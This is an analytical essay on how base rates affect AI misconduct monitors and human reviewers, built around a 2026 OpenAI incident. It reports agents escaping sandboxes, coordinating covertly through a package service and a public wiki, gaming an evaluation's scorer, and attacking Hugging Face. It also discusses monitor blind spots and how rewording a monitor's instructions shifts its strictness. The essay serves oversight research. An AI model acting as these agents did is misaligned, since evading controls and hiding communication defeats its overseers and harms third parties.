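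Bayes' rule shows how much the answers should change as AI-written texts become more common. When an AI wrote 20% of the texts, the odds that an AI wrote a given text are 1 to 4 before anyone reads it. At 80%, they are 4 to 1. For any text, the odds after reading should therefore be 16 times as high at 80% as at 20%, which is an increase of 2.77 in the natural logarithm of the odds.

The correct shift in log-odds was 2.77, which multiplies the odds by 16. Before post-training, the models shifted by only 0.18 to 1.40. Afterwards, five of the six shifted by 3.67 to 10.93, or 1.3 to 3.9 times the correct amount, while the sixth, OLMo 3 Think, shifted by only 1.21. The largest shift multiplied the odds by about 56,000. When the sentence gave the human share first, one model's shift fell from 10.65 to 5.61, still twice the correct amount.

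If a misconduct monitor gave the stated rate k times its proper weight but weighed the costs of errors correctly, its cut-off would be

**c = {k × ln[(1 − p)/p] + ln(net cost of a false alarm / net cost of a miss)} / d′**

If a monitor has d′ = 2, prevalence is 1% and a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, then k = 1 gives a neutral cut-off and the monitor misses 16% of serious cases. It would miss 38% with k = 1.3 and 90% with k = 2. A monitor that gave the stated rate too little weight, as the models did before post-training, would err towards false alarms instead.

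These figures may exaggerate the danger, because post-trained models gave more extreme odds overall. A model that overstates the evidence and the base rate equally will give the same yes-or-no answers as one that overstates neither. Laubrock therefore compared the shift with how much each model's odds varied from text to text. By this measure, the stated rate gained weight after post-training in five of the six models, but in only one of three with the other wording. Many of the models could also barely tell human from AI writing, and a judge with little useful evidence should rely heavily on the base rate. A monitor that recognises misconduct well might rely less on the base rate.

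Other details of the instructions also affected the criterion. Swapping the order of the two possible answers moved it by 0.78 on average, about as much as full feedback moved the drivers' criterion in the road experiment when hazards became rare. Staff who reword a monitor's instructions could therefore accidentally make the monitor stricter.

An AI monitor told that misconduct is rare might well become too reluctant to flag it, but the evidence for this comes from small models judging authorship, and the lowest rate they were given was 20%. Abbasi and colleagues calculated how rarity affects the precision of alerts, and *PreAct-Bench* accounts for rarity when scoring answers, but neither tested how a monitor responds to being told that misconduct is rare. A company could test its own monitor cheaply by running the same known cases through it several times, changing only the stated rate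 or leaving it out, and comparing sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c).

When monitors are layered in sequence, the correct base rate also differs between layers. In the ten-million-record example, serious misconduct occurs in one record in a million but in about one alert in 1,000. If a second model reads only the alerts, but its instructions give the rate for all records, it will apply a standard of evidence about 1,000 times too strict. It seems safer to leave the rate out of the instructions, have each model rate the strength of the evidence, and account for rarity only once, when choosing the threshold.

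## OpenAI's agents in 2026: warnings seen and not acted on

A good threshold achieves little if people dismiss the alerts it produces. In May and June 2026, OpenAI's staff noticed that some of the company's AI agents were getting around their restrictions during training and tests. The work continued, and in July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. If reviewers of AI behaviour become more likely to conclude that nothing is wrong when dangerous signs are rare, we might expect to see that in a case like this. But people can also fail to act on a warning for reasons unrelated to rarity.

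### From the first sighting to the shutdown

OpenAI described the events in a technical report in August. The company runs its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that restrict what an agent can reach. Many of the agents had no permission to use the internet, and most were supposed to work alone. In May, an agent that was missing a file left a note in a shared service for software packages, asking for the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board.

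By 26 May, agents had also found a way onto the internet through the service. Around that time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and internet access that the company had not allowed.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They also worked out that agents were using the package service as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

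Heavy use by the agents crashed the service late on 4 July. The next day, responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the security holes they knew about. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

By the end of the next day, agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. Their intrusion into Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July, when they ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of AI, later examined the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the new message board that week and 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how ExploitGym's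 automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual activity involving internal accounts. Staff began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later, and on 20 July they found evidence that their own agents were behind the break-in.

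| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | No known action |
| 27 June | A network scan, which they traced to agents using the message board | Advised that the evaluation could continue |
| 5–7 July | An administrator-level break-in to the package service | Repaired the service and resumed evaluations |
| 8–13 July | Nothing, as far as OpenAI has reported | Nothing |
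| 19 July | Unusual activity involving internal accounts | Began stopping the evaluation the same day |

In late May and on 27 June, people saw a warning and did not treat it as an emergency. During the intrusion, they apparently saw nothing. Eye-tracking researchers similarly distinguish targets that people looked at and rejected from targets they never looked at. A strict criterion can explain only why people reject something they have seen.

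### Places nobody was watching

Before the incident, OpenAI had monitors that read its models' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The monitors covered many of its largest training runs and most of the coding agents its staff used, but not the evaluations in this incident, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest.

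If this blind spot was to blame, the agents' activity should have gone unreported where no monitor ran and become obvious once one did, and both happened. OpenAI learned of the intrusion about a week late, through an alert about its own systems. When it later ran its monitors on records of the incident, they flagged the activity very effectively. The company estimates that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

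That estimate may be generous. For its review of past records, OpenAI used lessons from the incident to help its monitors recognise this kind of behaviour. If the current system benefits from the same lessons, it is being tested on an incident that it was improved to catch. A page would also only have put someone in the position the on-call staff were already in on 27 June, when they had an alert and knew about the message board.

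The lack of monitoring therefore explains the silence from 8 to 13 July well, but it doesn't explain the earlier inaction. Rarity might still be part of the reason the evaluations weren't monitored. Laboratory volunteers look at fewer items when targets are rare, and a company that has never found serious misconduct in its evaluations may see little reason to monitor them. But OpenAI says it made this choice because it thought coding agents and large training runs were riskier, since they combined capable models with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks.

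### Hacking in a hacking test

A network scan is less alarming in ExploitGym than in an office, because the agents' task is to attack software. Suppose agents scan the network in 90% of the runs in which they are escaping and 60% of the runs in which they are only doing their task, so that the likelihood ratio of a scan is 1.5. If one run in 1,000 involves an escape, a scan raises the odds to only about 1.5 in 1,000. Even an unbiased observer would let the run continue, because the scan barely distinguishes a dangerous run from a harmless one. In signal detection terms, the problem would be low sensitivity rather than a strict criterion.

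If this explanation is right, staff would dismiss anything that belongs in a hacking test but react to things that don't. The scan of 27 June fits that pattern. The message board fits less well, because agents working on separate tasks had no reason to be in contact. But OpenAI trains some of its agents to work in groups and gives them a tool for messaging one another, so someone who saw agents exchanging messages may not have realised that these agents didn't have permission.

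The sighting in late May is harder to explain this way. OpenAI's examples of messages from that month come from training on ordinary tasks, where nobody expects hacking, such as one that depended on a missing protein database file. OpenAI has not identified the run the team was watching, but if it was of this kind, forbidden internet access should have stood out.

Staff also traced the alert of 19 July to ExploitGym, but this time they stopped the evaluation, so a link to a hacking test did not always reassure them. They probably had much stronger evidence by then. Between the alert and the shutdown, agents took control of one of the machines underneath the test environment and read 956 stored secrets, which should not happen in an ordinary hacking test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also highlights that figure. Hugging Face had announced three days earlier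 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI says nothing connected the two events at first, but the news may have made its staff more alert.

### Warnings that did not reach the top

OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or realise how significant the agents' communication was. This largely explains why evaluations resumed on 7 July. Someone who knows that hundreds of agents have been teaching one another to get through a security hole might ask what the agents will try next, instead of just closing the hole in that one service.

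Ignorance doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, however, because the on-call staff knew about the message board on 27 June and advised against stopping. We don't know whether the team that saw it in May wanted to stop.

The two failures are also hard to separate, because people seldom pass on something they consider minor. A warning that has to go through several people needs each of them to find it serious enough. If each person passes on a share e of the serious warnings, and their decisions are independent, the share that gets through k people is

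**eᵏ**

If three people in a chain each pass on 70% of the serious warnings they receive, only 34% reach the top, even though none of them looks especially careless. An investigator who interviewed only the leaders would blame poor communication, but each warning was also lost because somebody judged that it could wait.

It may also have been unclear whether the agents' behaviour was a matter for security engineers or for alignment researchers, who study whether models do what people intend. OpenAI writes that such behaviour doesn't always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognising it can take experts from several teams. Security engineers look for intruders and faulty software, while alignment researchers would be more interested in why the agents tried to get out. In the baggage experiments, volunteers who kept finding water bottles were no better at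 finding a gun. Similarly, responders who had found and repaired a security hole may have had no reason to look for a pattern in the agents' behaviour.

OpenAI says the causes of the incident included weaknesses in how it escalated and responded to early warnings. As a remedy, it is writing rules for when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart.

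### What it costs to stop

A person on call can also use the rule for the best cut-off to decide when to halt a run. If letting a dangerous run continue is nine times as bad as stopping a harmless one, staff should stop whenever the probability of danger is above 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, they should stop whenever the probability is above 1%. People who think stopping a harmless run does a lot of harm will therefore want more evidence first, and they may be right.

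If the disruption of stopping work held OpenAI's staff back, they should have hesitated most when stopping was most disruptive. There is little evidence that they did. On 27 June, they had only an evaluation to halt, which is much less disruptive than pausing training, as the company later did. After the outage, responders were willing to take the package service offline. OpenAI doesn't report that anyone argued about delays in May or June. However, it is building tools that would let responders quickly halt evaluations across the company, so stopping one may have been awkward at the time.

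OpenAI has since changed what staff have to prove. Under the rule in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams about likely violations of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If "conclusively" means being 95% sure, staff will stop whenever the probability of danger is above 5%. That cut-off is right if failing to stop is 19 times as bad as stopping needlessly.

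The new rule would probably have changed the outcome on 27 June if the alert had counted as severe enough, because the responders had established where the scan came from but not that it was harmless.

### Did the staff demand too much evidence?

If people have a conservative criterion, we would expect them to see a warning, understand roughly what it is, and still not call it serious. That describes what happened on 27 June fairly well. The staff also had little reason to expect a serious case. AI News reported that by March, OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents had produced about 1,000 moderate alerts and none at the highest level.

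But the same decision would follow if the on-call staff thought that the scan was a normal part of a hacking test, or that stopping would cost too much. To tell these apart, we would need to know how they treated other alerts. Researchers calculate a person's criterion from two error rates:

**c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]**

If we count the events of late May, 27 June and 19 July as three serious warnings, and assume staff acted on one of them, the hit rate is one third. With only three cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%, and that range assumes the cases were independent, which they were not.

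The false-alarm rate is unknown because OpenAI has not published how often its staff halted harmless runs, and the three decisions are compatible with either a low rate or a high one. If staff halted one harmless run in 1,000, d′ would be about 2.7 and c about 1.8, meaning they could tell dangerous runs from harmless ones fairly well but demanded strong evidence before halting a run. If they halted one in five, d′ would be about 0.4 and c about 0.6, and their main problem would be that they could hardly tell the difference.

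A high criterion (c) would not be enough to show a low-prevalence effect. There would also have to be evidence that the staff's criterion was lower when serious incidents were more common, or when staff believed they were.

Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. We are reading about the alert of 27 June because of what happened in July, and nobody has published the alerts from the same weeks that came to nothing. OpenAI seems undecided about how badly its staff erred. In its technical report, it writes that with the benefit of hindsight some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In the summary it published the same day, it uses "should have", which, unlike "could have", means that somebody made a mistake.

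The evidence is strongest for two explanations: nobody was monitoring the evaluations during the intrusion, and the leaders who let them resume didn't know about the message board. The most likely explanation for 27 June is that staff thought hacking was normal in a hacking test. They may also have applied a strict criterion, but nobody can now measure it. Cost may have played a part, but there is little evidence that it did.

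Almost all of this account comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how people see its mistakes. METR and Redwood Research could not check it, because their agreement with the company covered the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's safeguards or its internal investigation. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the terms to a plane-crash inquiry in which the wreckage is already gone and investigators have only days to read thousands of pages of logs (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

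### Lists of incidents

The public record of agents misbehaving was already substantial before July, whereas it might have been thin if people who follow AI had been drifting towards "nothing here". METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intentions, including agents that broke out of sandboxes, invented results and tried to cover their tracks. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR gathered the cases for a risk report that came out in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

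METR found 18 of the cases in its own tests. Another 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models. Companies shared the last two anonymously. In 25 cases, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to hide something. In five, its deception could have fooled a user who looked more closely.

These figures don't measure how common misconduct is. METR didn't count how many records people had searched, and it picked the cases from its own tests because they were interesting. It considered more than 100 solutions in those tests to be cheating, but listed only some of them. The 57% share of cases with deception is therefore likely to be higher than the share among all misconduct. A company that publishes detailed reports will also appear in the list more often than one that publishes little, even if its models behave better.

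METR adds that routine monitoring could have caught every case on the list, if companies had applied it. This supports the view that unwatched places are a large part of the problem, but the list can include only incidents that someone found. An agent that had successfully erased the evidence would not be on it, and METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or report.

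In September, OpenAI disclosed six new safety incidents and introduced an internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In October, it disclosed four more (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI rated two of those four "critical", but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

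The total grew as OpenAI reviewed old records with better monitors and a new policy on what to publish, so the increase doesn't mean that its agents were behaving worse in the autumn. The delay suggests that serious misconduct had been more common than anyone outside the company knew. If staff were also unaware, they underestimated it partly because they had missed cases themselves, and searchers who underestimate how common a target is need even more evidence before they report one.

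### The wiki that came back to life

In May, OpenAI's agents began using DseWiki, a publicly readable German wiki for programmers, as a message board. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts, while Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counts 18,000 messages under 3,700 names that the agents had given themselves. The agents shared test answers and ways to get out of their sandboxes.

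The wiki's moderators noticed the activity and began deleting pages in June, and an agent responded by posting a workaround for the others on a backup page. Nolan reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI looked at the site. The researchers who later reconstructed the events took this as a sign that OpenAI's staff had found the agents and shut them down. The public heard nothing about the events for weeks afterward.

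The researchers, who included Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, found the posts in late August. They told Reuters they had been searching the internet for signs of unauthorised behaviour by AI agents. OpenAI confirmed the case after Reuters reported it. The company said it had not disclosed the episode earlier because the misbehaviour was "similar to the ones we'd shared" (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

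If the researchers are right about how the activity ended, OpenAI's staff recognised the misconduct and stopped it, so this was not a miss in the psychologists' sense. The company then decided that it wasn't worth announcing. The decision to publish has its own cut-off, which depends partly on embarrassment, and that was considerable for OpenAI in late July. The law may also matter. EU rules require companies to report serious incidents with the most powerful models, while no US law required OpenAI to disclose this one. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when.

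Reviewers could come to share a judgement in OpenAI's explanation. If every new case resembles an old one, no single case seems worth reporting, however many there are. But they would be responding to familiar events, whereas the low-prevalence effect concerns rare ones.

Other outsiders soon found more, and Fortune (2026) reported in September that rogue agents had reached a further 12 websites. One university's public statistics page showed agents requesting the same news page tens of thousands of times. Hardly anyone had been looking for such traces, though they were easy to see.

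### Experts who had seen it all before

Some security specialists were unimpressed by the July disclosures. Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, told Axios (*AI agents have a history of escaping tests*) that the AI companies' "fear-mongering" was causing a "collective eye roll" among practitioners. He said his team had seen similar breakouts in 2019. During a trial on a co-founder's home network, an agent logged into a device with a default password it had found online, got past a badly configured firewall and started scanning other systems. Evan Peña of Armadin, another security company, described an agent that tried to break out of the machine hosting an exercise because the answer might be on the system behind it.

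Antani and Peña were relaxed about escapes because they had seen them before. The low-prevalence effect concerns things that people hardly ever see, so it doesn't explain their reaction, though it may sound like a drift towards "nothing here".

They also thought action was needed. Both recommended treating agents like employees who might turn against the company, by limiting their permissions and recording everything they do on a network. A specialist can find an event unremarkable and still act on it every time. Experts in the same article were surprised that AI companies had lacked the controls to notice an escape as it happened.

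Familiarity could be more dangerous in someone who has no such routine. If most escapes from a sandbox end harmlessly, a reviewer may assume the next one will too, even if it leads to 700 agents attacking another company. The reviewer would then be failing to distinguish a serious incident from common minor ones, a task the baggage experiments did not test.

### The reaction after July

Within days of the break-in, AI executives were demanding that OpenAI release more details, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI shut down the family of models behind the attack. It also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. According to Fortune (2026), the company had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI called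 these pauses "pacing", a word also used in the title of the open letter "Pacing the Frontier".

Members of the US Congress stepped up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August. Axios reported that other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents.

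In the AI case, there is only weak evidence that people grow complacent while serious incidents are rare, and only weak evidence that they become more alert after a vivid one. The airport officers in the 2013 study showed a similar pattern when they became readier to report threats after a block of bags in which threats were common.

Evidence of a drift would require the same people to judge similar warnings at different times and become stricter. The warnings between May and July differed from one another and went to different people. If anything, the response grew with the evidence. Staff let the evaluation continue after a network scan, repaired the service after an administrator-level break-in, and stopped the evaluation when agents were taking over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

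The timing also fits poorly with the idea that a vivid event made people more alert. Staff began stopping the evaluation on 19 July, a day before they found out what their agents had done to Hugging Face. The long pause in training came afterwards, but it had more than one cause. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might be capable of critical cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's published safety framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, although the incident had underlined the urgency.

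OpenAI now demands less evidence before stopping a run, since its 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. Outsiders can't tell whether this change reflects a sudden reversal of bias or a rational response to the incident. A perfectly rational company would have made the same change, because the incident showed that dangerous runs were more common than staff had assumed and that missing one could do more harm. If a company raises its estimate of dangerous runs from one in 1,000 to one in 50, the likelihood ratio it needs before stopping falls to about a twentieth of what it was, even if its view of how much harm each kind of mistake does stays the same.

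The reactions also don't look like the over-calling that can follow when targets grow rare, because they came after a serious case. Most of those who reacted most strongly, such as legislators and attorneys general, had never reviewed an agent's records, so we can't infer from their alarm whether the reviewers' standards changed.
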